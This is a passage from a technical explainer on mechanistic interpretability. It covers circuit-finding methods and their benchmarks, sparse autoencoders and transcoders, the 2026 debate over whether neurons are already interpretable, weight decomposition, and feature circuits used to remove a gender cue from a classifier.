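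### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, kept EAP's single backward pass but changed what it computes. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradient with a coefficient ρ:

score(n) = (z′_n − z_n) · ρ_n

The coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides a network's output among its parts, layer by layer, under rules meant to keep the total constant. In a transformer, most of the rules treat some quantity as fixed during the backward pass. For example, a common nonlinear function in MLP blocks multiplies each number x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x. An ordinary gradient includes the change in that factor, but RelP holds the factor at its current value. Similar rules fix the divisor in normalisation and the attention weights.

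Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both kinds of score with real patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did better in the other models they tried, with the largest gains for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

The rule for attention keeps the attention weights fixed, so the score leaves out any effect a component has by changing which positions a later head attends to, which is how the S-Inhibition Heads work in the IOI circuit. The comparison covered only one behaviour and scored nodes instead of edges. RelP and EAP-IG often select different components for the same task, so a good correlation on IOI doesn't show which method to prefer for other behaviours.

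### Learning a mask

All of these scores treat each edge as if it were the only one to change. Mask-learning methods adjust all the edges together. Each edge gets a number m between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the clean signal it carries:

x_v = Σ [m_uv z_u + (1 − m_uv) z′_u]

The sum runs over the senders u. The model's weights stay frozen while training adjusts the masks to minimise

D(full model ‖ masked model) + λ Σ m_uv

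The divergence term keeps the output close to the full model's. The other term penalises every edge that stays open, so a larger λ gives a smaller circuit. After training, the researcher rounds each mask to 0 or 1. Subnetwork Probing, Uniform Gradient Sampling and Edge Pruning are methods of this kind.

A trained mask can fit behaviour the model never learned. As a control, Conmy and colleagues ran Subnetwork Probing on a reset network, where it still reduced the divergence, though less than in the trained network. They took this as a sign that Subnetwork Probing is somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that do not exist.

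### What the methods cost

The table counts passes for one pair of prompts on GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges. It assumes one clean run, one corrupted run, and 1,000 steps of mask training, a number chosen for illustration.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Patching every edge separately | 32,493 | 0 |
| ACDC | up to 32,493 | 0 |
| EAP | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG with five steps | 6 | 5 |
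| RelP | 2 | 1 |
| Learned mask | 1,002 | 1,000 |

EAP-IG needs six forward passes rather than seven because its last blended prompt is the clean prompt. A variant that blends the activations in each layer instead of the token vectors multiplies the work by the number of layers.

ACDC needs fewer passes than the maximum, probably because it can skip the inputs of any node that has already lost all its outgoing edges. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) measured between 3,401 and 19,940 passes across ten behaviours. The published algorithm tests each edge once, so the number of tests grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, although Syed and colleagues describe the compute required as growing exponentially. That is still too many tests for a large model, where each pass is also slower.

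### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers had usually tested each new method on their own choice of tasks and measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared benchmark with fixed prompts, fixed corrupted versions of those prompts, and a hidden test set. Its tasks are IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt, and school science questions from the existing ARC test. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to perform IOI with a circuit they had specified in advance.

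They define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Each method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If C_k is the circuit with a proportion k of the edges, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

A high CPR (circuit performance ratio) means that the circuits do the task well, while a CMD (circuit-model distance) near 0 means that they behave like the model. Circuits can have a high CPR without a CMD near 0, because leaving out the components that work against the right answer can make a circuit outperform the whole model. On IOI in Gemma-2, EAP-IG reached a CPR of 3.20, so across the range of sizes its circuits averaged about three times the full model's effect, which made them strong on the task but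 unlike the model in behaviour.

The table gives some of the CMD results, where lower is better. The last column is for the model with the known circuit and shows how well each method's scores separate the true edges from the others. In that column, higher is better and 1 is a perfect score.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | Colours, Qwen | Harder ARC, Llama | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
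| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blended prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask (Uniform Gradient Sampling) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

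Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended prompts did best on average across CPR and CMD, with plain EAP, the other EAP-IG variant and the learned mask still competitive. Real patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, even though EAP and EAP-IG only approximate it. They suggest this is because it runs so slowly that they had to use fewer examples, and because testing edges separately may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

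Small differences in CMD deserve little weight. The integral weights all circuit sizes equally, so circuits with under 2% of the edges, the ones people can hope to read, account for only 2% of it. A method whose circuits failed completely below that size and were perfect above it would still score about 0.02. The overall leader also did slightly worse than plain EAP at identifying the edges of the known circuit.

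The benchmark's other track tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition. A method that learns the location from labelled examples did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the raw entries of the activation vector.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a later round in which three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods, none of which scored best in every comparison. One team averaged the scores from EAP, both kinds of EAP-IG and a learned mask that started from EAP-IG's scores. On IOI in GPT-2 small this raised CPR from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43, but the team submitted results only for the two smallest models. Another team drew repeated samples of the training prompts and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. It also fixed the proportion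 of positive edges in the circuit. Its CMD scores were among the best on most tasks, including 0.01 for IOI in Qwen, but on the colour questions in Llama it did worse than EAP, scoring 0.45 against 0.09.

### One search policy for many behaviours

Every method so far starts again from nothing for each new behaviour. Khadka trained a single policy, MechRL, to do the pruning by reinforcement learning. For each behaviour in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG first reduces the graph to its 3,000 highest-scoring edges. The policy then repeatedly chooses to cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, to cut everything leaving one component, or to stop. After each cut, one pass of the model measures the faithfulness f of what remains, and the policy's reward is the change in

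Φ = w(1 − k/3000) − λ max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of edges left and τ is the target faithfulness. Smaller circuits earn more, but λ is large, so falling below the target costs more than the cut gains.

Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviours (four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and Python documentation completion). With its weights frozen, the policy then produced circuits for seven unseen behaviours, including subject–verb agreement and simple syllogisms. Their faithfulness ranged from 0.83 to nearly 1, and they contained most or all of the components identified in earlier studies. The policy did more than copy EAP-IG's ranking, because 30–50% of the edges it kept would have been left out of a circuit of the same size chosen by score alone.

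The learned policy is not yet a practical replacement for ACDC. ACDC found smaller circuits on nine of the ten behaviours in Khadka's comparison. For IOI, its circuit had 211 edges, while the policy's had 1,123. The policy needs about 2,500 passes per behaviour, while ACDC averaged about 8,300. But training the policy took around 600,000 passes, so it would have to be used on roughly 100 behaviours to make up for that. A short round of extra training on a new behaviour improves its circuit but takes about 40,000 passes, more than ACDC uses for the whole search. Khadka does not claim that the policy reduces total compute, only that a search procedure can be learned and reused.

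### Circuits with proofs

A circuit that matches the model on a thousand prompts may still fail on the next one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, found circuits that provably match the model over a whole continuous region of inputs. For every input z within a set distance of the chosen examples, they prove

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

where f_C is the circuit's output, f_G is the full network's and δ is a tolerance. To do so, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs, then checks that the difference can never exceed δ. A second guarantee covers the ablation. It holds for every combination of values that the parts outside the circuit could take over a region of inputs, so the result doesn't depend on a choice between zero and mean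 ablation.

Removing components one at a time, as ACDC does, can stop while the circuit is still larger than necessary. If two components cancel each other out, removing either one breaks the circuit, so the search keeps both, even though removing the pair would do no harm. Hadad and colleagues also prove that this can't happen if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Under certain conditions, their two guarantees together are monotonic, and the simple search then ends with a circuit from which no set of components can be removed without breaking the guarantees. Finding the smallest possible circuit requires a slower algorithm.

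The experiments used small image classifiers, with circuits of about 5 to 66 neurons or filters. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, an ordinary search took 0.23 seconds and produced circuits of about 16 filters, which stayed within the tolerance in 46.5% of cases. The provable search took about 50 minutes and produced circuits of about 19 filters, which always stayed within the tolerance. Nobody has done this for a language model, and current verifiers can't handle networks of that size. The proof also covers only the match between outputs, not whether a person's account of what the circuit does is correct.

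### What the researcher still has to choose

Edges are usually better units than whole nodes. Keeping a node brings in all its outgoing edges, including many that the behaviour doesn't use, which is why node circuits score so badly on the benchmark. The extra edges can also make a circuit look better than it is. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing edge of the selected nodes, not just those ACDC had chosen, accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points. Splitting MLP blocks into neurons gives finer detail, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that the neurons that mattered changed greatly from one example to the next. It also found that circuits of heads and blocks were stable but looked much alike across tasks.

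With ACDC, the researcher sets the circuit's size indirectly, through the threshold τ. Khadka ran ACDC at thresholds of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01 and kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.9. With EAP or EAP-IG, the researcher sets the number of edges directly. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, or about 325 to 650 in GPT-2 small, that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. They ranked edges by the absolute size of their scores. Taking only edges that help the right answer would have given better-performing circuits, but would have left out components like the Negative Name Movers. A greedy search through the scored edges gave more faithful circuits than taking the highest-scoring edges, and needs no further runs of the model.

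Researchers have not agreed on how many examples to use. Khadka used 20 prompt pairs per behaviour, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 100, and Hanna and colleagues generated 1,000 for IOI. Methods that need less computation make larger samples practical. For 1,000 pairs, EAP needs 2,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes if each prompt runs separately, while ACDC could need more than 32 million passes. Faster methods also make it practical to repeat the search on fresh samples and keep only the edges that appear in most runs, as Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend.

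## Decomposing a whole network without choosing a behaviour

Circuit searches such as ACDC and EAP take the network's parts as given, usually attention heads and MLP blocks. In general decomposition, the researcher has to find the parts, typically by running the network on a large sample of ordinary text, recording the activations, and looking for simpler parts that account for all of them.

Since 2023, the usual tool has been the sparse autoencoder, which was meant to undo superposition. In October 2026, a public dispute began over whether real networks contain superposition.

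### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers train one for a particular place in the model, such as the residual stream after a given layer, and leave the model's own weights alone. For an activation h, the encoder computes how strongly each feature is present:

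f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from these strengths:

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so apart from the constant b_dec this is the sum x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … from the definition of a feature. Training adjusts both matrices and both constants to minimise the following loss, averaged over millions of activations:

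L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i

The squared distance between h and ĥ is the reconstruction error. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, so it favours descriptions that use few of them. The directions have a fixed length of 1 because otherwise training could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths, without making the descriptions any sparser.

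In a small invented example, the activation has two entries, and the SAE has learned three features: d₁ = (1, 0) for French text, d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) for computer code and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87) for legal text. The encoder uses the same three directions and subtracts 0.2 from each result, and λ is 0.4. The activation on one token is (4, 0.3).

| Step | French | Code | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply h by the feature's direction | 4.00 | −1.74 | −2.26 |
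| Subtract 0.2 | 3.80 | −1.94 | −2.46 |
| Apply ReLU | 3.80 | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 3.8 × (1, 0) = (3.8, 0). Its error is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13 and its penalty is 0.4 × 3.8 = 1.52, for a loss of 1.65. An exact reconstruction, with 4.17 of French and 0.35 of code, would have no error but a penalty of 1.81. Training therefore leads to the inexact reconstruction, which understates the French feature and drops the 0.3, whether that was noise or something the model uses.

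A common variant, TopK, keeps the k largest strengths on each token and sets the rest to zero, which fixes the sparsity directly and makes the penalty unnecessary. The method doesn't determine how long the list of features should be. The model card for *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* describes an SAE trained on 200 million tokens, with a list 16 times as long as the activation vector. An earlier SAE for a larger model in the same family was trained on 50 million tokens and had a list only four times as long as the activation vector.

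### Labelling the features

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces thousands of unlabelled directions, called features. To find out what a feature represents, researchers read the passages that activate it most strongly. When Anthropic decomposed Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, one feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the SAE was trained only on text.

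Nobody can read passages for every feature, so language models write most of the labels. An OpenAI project introduced the standard procedure in 2023, for neurons, and it works the same way for features:

1. Collect passages on which the feature is strongly active, and record its strength at each token.
2. Give these to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short description.
3. Give another model only the description and some new passages, and have it predict the feature's strength at each token.
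4. Score the description by how well the predicted strengths match the real ones.

A label obtained this way describes what activates a feature or neuron, and it can leave out the effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the residual stream, both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description, based on when it is active, does not mention John.

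This work produces a searchable catalogue of features. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts feature lists for many open models, including the lists from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 and Alibaba's Qwen Scope. On its *qwen3.5-9b* page, a visitor can search feature descriptions by topic, open a feature at random, or enter a sentence and see which features it activates.

Browsing such a list can reveal things that nobody would have written prompts for. In the Claude 3 Sonnet study, a feature for backdoors in computer code was also active on pictures of hidden cameras. A study of code security would have had no reason to include such pictures in its prompts.

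### Transcoders

An SAE takes in an activation and returns an approximation of the same activation. A transcoder takes in what an MLP block reads and returns an approximation of what the block writes. The equations barely change:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec, L = ‖MLP(h) − ŷ‖² + λ Σ f_i

Each transcoder feature therefore has one direction that it reads and another that it writes. Suppose an MLP block adds "basketball" to the stream whenever the text contains both "Michael" and "Jordan". An SAE trained on the block's output would find the basketball feature, but not the rule that produces it. A transcoder feature could read each name with a weight of 1 and subtract 1.5. With both names present, its strength is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, and with only one, ReLU returns 0. The rule is visible in those weights without running the model, which is why transcoders are popular for building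 circuits.

A transcoder is trained only to match the block's outputs, so the block itself might compute them differently. Transcoders also leave out attention, which has been difficult for SAEs too.

### Known faults

The part of the activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct can matter a great deal to the model's predictions. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a state-of-the-art SAE into a language model, so that later layers receive ĥ in place of h, reduces next-word prediction to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the original's computing power. This estimate is for a single SAE, and studying a circuit of features requires several at once.

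Published figures had looked much better because researchers usually compared the damage with that of deleting the activation. Suppose the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) is 2.0, but rises to 2.4 with the SAE inserted and to 10 with the activation deleted. The SAE has "recovered" (10 − 2.4) / (10 − 2) = 95% of the loss, but a rise from 2.0 to 2.4 would still be a serious setback for a good model. In the discussion under Bushnaq's post, Leo Gao agreed that this baseline gives misleadingly large numbers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the conversion into computing power was hard to do properly, and said nobody yet knew how to evaluate an SAE's quality. Newer SAEs may do better, but the trade-off between error and sparsity is built into the loss used to train them.

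Another fault is that an SAE's list of features varies with how it is trained. In a longer list, a single feature for dogs may split into features for poodles, terriers and sheepdogs. This is called feature splitting, and it means the number of features depends partly on the length the researcher chose. Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting values also learn partly different lists, since many sets of directions achieve nearly the same loss. A feature that appears in one run but not in the next is weak evidence that the model has such a part.

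Plausible labels are weak evidence too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The error arose because they ran many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. The paper cites similar results in AI, where SAEs and several other methods produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A likely reason is that even a random network turns each word into a distinctive vector. An SAE can then find a direction for "dog" that reflects the text rather than anything the network learned in training. Running the same procedure on a random network is an easy control for this.

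The decoder also assumes that features add up, and that more of a direction means more of the same thing. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, learned a single vector that made a language model do four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths, and also two vectors that each induced one task but together induced an unrelated third. These results show that a feature's label can be right at one strength and wrong at another. They don't show how often a model's ordinary features behave this way, because Hewitt searched for vectors with these effects.

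Shafran, Geiger and Geva, in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, note that SAEs often do poorly in tests of whether a feature has the effect expected from its label. They instead build each feature from a group of the model's own neurons, whereas an SAE learns a new direction from scratch. Other researchers have dropped learned features altogether.

### Cammarata's case against superposition

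Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that researchers can study neurons directly because there is little to untangle. Cammarata had helped to create the older view as a co-author of *Zoom In*. Cammarata describes the new essay as informal and as a working hypothesis.

Cammarata has withdrawn the original evidence. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron from *Zoom In* detects a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata also re-examined the car feature that seemed to be spread over several dog neurons, and found that nothing in the network uses that combination of neurons. It was the only such circuit Cammarata had seen, and as far as Cammarata knows, nobody has published another.

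The people who first studied the image model InceptionV1 could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. In new experiments, Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broad categories, such as many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular cars. If networks used superposition when they ran out of neurons, the neurons in the small versions should have combined unrelated things. This is the most direct evidence in the essay, since the two accounts predict different results. However, it comes from image models, and Cammarata judged what counted as interpretable.

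For language models the evidence is more preliminary. In Qwen3-32B, as in most recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

a = SiLU(w_gate · h) × (w_up · h)

SiLU is a smoother relative of ReLU. The gate is close to zero when its input is strongly negative. The other number can have either sign, so the neuron can add its output vector to the residual stream or subtract it. Cammarata treats these two cases as separate "poles" of the neuron. Early audits suggest that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

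Older figures were much lower. The OpenAI labelling project of 2023, which Cammarata started, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure. In the same year, an Anthropic study of a one-layer model scored neurons for interpretability on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. But these figures can't be used to tell how much cleaner networks have become, because the OpenAI project tested how well a written description predicted a neuron's activity, while the new audits count how many functions a neuron has. The models and labelling tools have also changed.

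The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata says it changes with how weak activations are treated. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which an auditor could count as one job or several. Reviewers of an early draft wanted a number, and Cammarata kept this one as a rough guide.

Cammarata explains neurons that still look mixed by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect new things related to what it already detects during training. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think it had two unrelated meanings. But almost any two meanings can be joined by some chain of associations, so this explanation needs evidence from the course of training,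 as in this example.

### Testing the neurons of one model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, appeared on 10 November. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Another expert, called the shared expert, processes every token.

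They first tested how many neurons matter at a time. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero on every forward pass raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from values above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Bushnaq argues that a few per cent of loss is not trivial in a good model, but the increase is small given that more than nine in ten activations were removed.

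Next they asked how many different things a neuron does. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used it, then grouped similar patterns into "modes". This way, they didn't have to judge whether two passages of text looked related. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. They also used random directions as baselines, because finding equally tidy modes there would mean the result wasn't specific to neurons.

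Finally, AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in several ways:

| Test | What another model did with the description | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Judged whether a passage would activate the neuron, compared with random text | 95% accuracy |
| Simulation | Predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token; these replaced the real ones | Recovered 73% of the damage from ablation that could be restored |
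| Synthesis | Wrote new text to activate the neuron | Activated it more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of text |

Detection is the easiest of these. A description as vague as "American places" would separate a passage about Colorado from most random text. Simulation is much harder to pass with a vague description, because it requires predicting how strongly the neuron activates at each token, and the score measures the effect on the model's own predictions. The 73% figure applies only where the neuron is strongly active.

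Other groups have reached compatible results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features, which removes one of the main reasons for training an SAE on an MLP block. Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, looked at what neurons write instead of what activates them, as with the neuron for "John". A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

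### The critics

Other researchers quoted in the news report on the essay had mixed early reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the work little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, thinks it gives the public an unrealistic picture, because researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Nanda finds it interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Nanda also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far.

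Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because it is possible to know what most neurons mainly do without knowing how hundreds of thousands of neurons together produce an answer. Cammarata has since said that some readers took the claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

The most detailed published criticism is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by a group that writes as inneratom-ai (2026). The group repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each model must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those that are not mixtures of experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest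 model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose less in the other families, from 1.4-fold in Granite to sixfold in Qwen3.

They also recalculated the main figure. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but also kept every neuron in the shared expert. Together, that makes about 18% of the model's active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together would reduce this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

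Neurons in mixture-of-experts models look unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two such models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups from a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those two models therefore comes from sorting the tokens beforehand. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

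None of this tests whether each neuron has a single clear meaning. A larger model stores more information, so it could need more neurons per token even if each neuron did. The rising number of neurons per token still makes it harder to understand a whole computation. The group plans a separate study of the 90% claim.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most relevant to a concept were consistently polysemantic, across several models and datasets. Different concepts tended to activate the same neuron in different ranges, with little overlap. If so, researchers who look only at a neuron's strongest activations will find one meaning and miss others that appear at weaker activations. Tigges and colleagues can reply that the weak activations contribute little to the loss, at least in their model.

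Some of the disagreement may come from treating superposition as a single question for the whole network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. All the layers share the stream, so information needs to be compressed far more there. Superposition everywhere would also produce too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. On this view, researchers could read MLP neurons directly but would still need something like an SAE for the stream.

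Clean neurons would not guarantee clean connections either. A neuron that writes direction d affects a later neuron that reads direction e in proportion to e · d. Because directions in a crowded residual stream overlap, e · d can be large even when the two neurons are unrelated. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls such connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. The paper predates Cammarata's essay and takes the older view that neurons are polysemantic, but the problem would remain even if neurons were clean. Anthropic had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that someone reading only the weights would take for working parts, although the features they connect were never active together in millions of tokens.

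### Decomposing the weights

SAEs and neuron studies describe activations, which are the results of the network's computations. Another approach is to decompose the weights, which carry out those computations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits the weights into parameter components that must sum to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and as few as possible should be needed on any given input.

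The simplest kind of piece reads one direction v and writes one direction u, so a weight matrix becomes

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

A great many sums give the same matrix, and training has to find one whose pieces are useful separately. For each input, a small extra network assigns every piece c an importance g_c between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the piece by

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

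where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays at full strength. A piece with importance 0 can end up anywhere between absent and full strength, and the network's output should stay the same regardless. Training penalises changes in the output and also penalises the total importance, so that it labels a piece important only where the network needs it.

Decomposing the weights has some advantages over an SAE. An SAE can always add another feature for another breed of dog, but if the network handles all breeds with the same weights, there is less reason for a weight decomposition to split them. The pieces must also sum to W, so they don't leave part of the network unexplained, whereas an SAE does through its reconstruction error. The description of which pieces matter on a given input can still be wrong.

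*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, May 2026) applied an improved version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a small language model. VPD replaces the random numbers r_c with values chosen to do as much damage as possible, because random values rarely hit on the one combination that reveals a missing piece. In a 2026 LessWrong post, the researchers argue that their results cast some doubt on the faithfulness of the subnetworks found by most other methods.

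*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also decomposes the attention layers, and uses the pieces to trace how the model produced its output on a few prompts. The researchers consider the approach more or less ready for the larger models that people care about, though results from a small model can't show whether training on those would take too much compute or whether the pieces would still be readable.

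VPD found fewer working pieces in the small model's MLP blocks than those blocks have neurons. Linsefors, who contributed to the work, counts this as evidence against superposition there, because a network that packed extra mechanisms into its neurons should have more pieces than neurons. The inference holds only if VPD finds nearly all the pieces, since missing the rare ones or merging several into one would also produce a low count.

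## Building circuits from features and neurons

A circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks shows where a computation happens, but one block can do many unrelated jobs. General decomposition splits the network into finer parts, either features or neurons. A researcher can then choose a behaviour, score each part by its effect on that behaviour, and draw a circuit whose nodes have readable labels.

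### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from features in Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer. Each activation equals the SAE's sum of features plus an error, the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. Replacing the activation with the features and the error doesn't change the model's output, but it makes each of them a separate node that a researcher can patch. The errors are worth keeping because they account for 1–15% of the variance in the activations.

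The search works the same way as it does for attention heads. Marks and colleagues estimated each node's effect with integrated gradients, using ten steps between the clean and corrupted values, and kept the nodes whose effect exceeded a threshold. They then did the same for edges.

The method was tested on subject–verb agreement, with sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to recover half of it. Some of the nodes in the feature circuits were error nodes, which nobody can label, and the circuits did much worse without the error nodes from the residual stream.

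The circuit they analysed in detail, for sentences with a relative clause like this one, had 86 nodes. Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote verbs to match. Others detect the start of the relative clause and help carry the subject's number to its end. The account is easy to follow, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so most of the model's performance came from parts outside it.

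### Removing an unwanted cue

Marks and colleagues also used a feature circuit to repair a classifier. They trained the classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, its answers matched gender far more often than profession.

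Their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), starts by finding the circuit behind the classifier's accuracy on the training data. The circuit had 67 features. The researchers read the passages that activated each feature and looked at the words it promoted. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, such as those that promote female-associated language in biographies of women, and set all 55 to zero.

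| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then more training on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using the balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on the balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

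The predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about 50% of the time. The worst group is whichever of the four (male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses) the classifier gets wrong most often. After some extra training on the same biased data, the edited classifier performed nearly as well as one trained on balanced data, although the biased data included no male nurses.

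This is good evidence that the labels were accurate enough to act on, but weaker evidence that SHIFT would find a cue nobody suspects, because the researchers had built the gender cue into the data.

General decomposition can also identify behaviours to study. Marks and colleagues automatically grouped passages on which Pythia-70M's activations or gradients were similar, treated each group as a behaviour, and produced thousands of circuits without writing any prompts. In one group, the model continues a numbered series, for example by predicting "4" after "A" when "A3" appeared earlier. The circuit combined features that find the earlier "3" with features that add one. How to evaluate thousands of such circuits is still an open problem.

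### How to build an attribution graph

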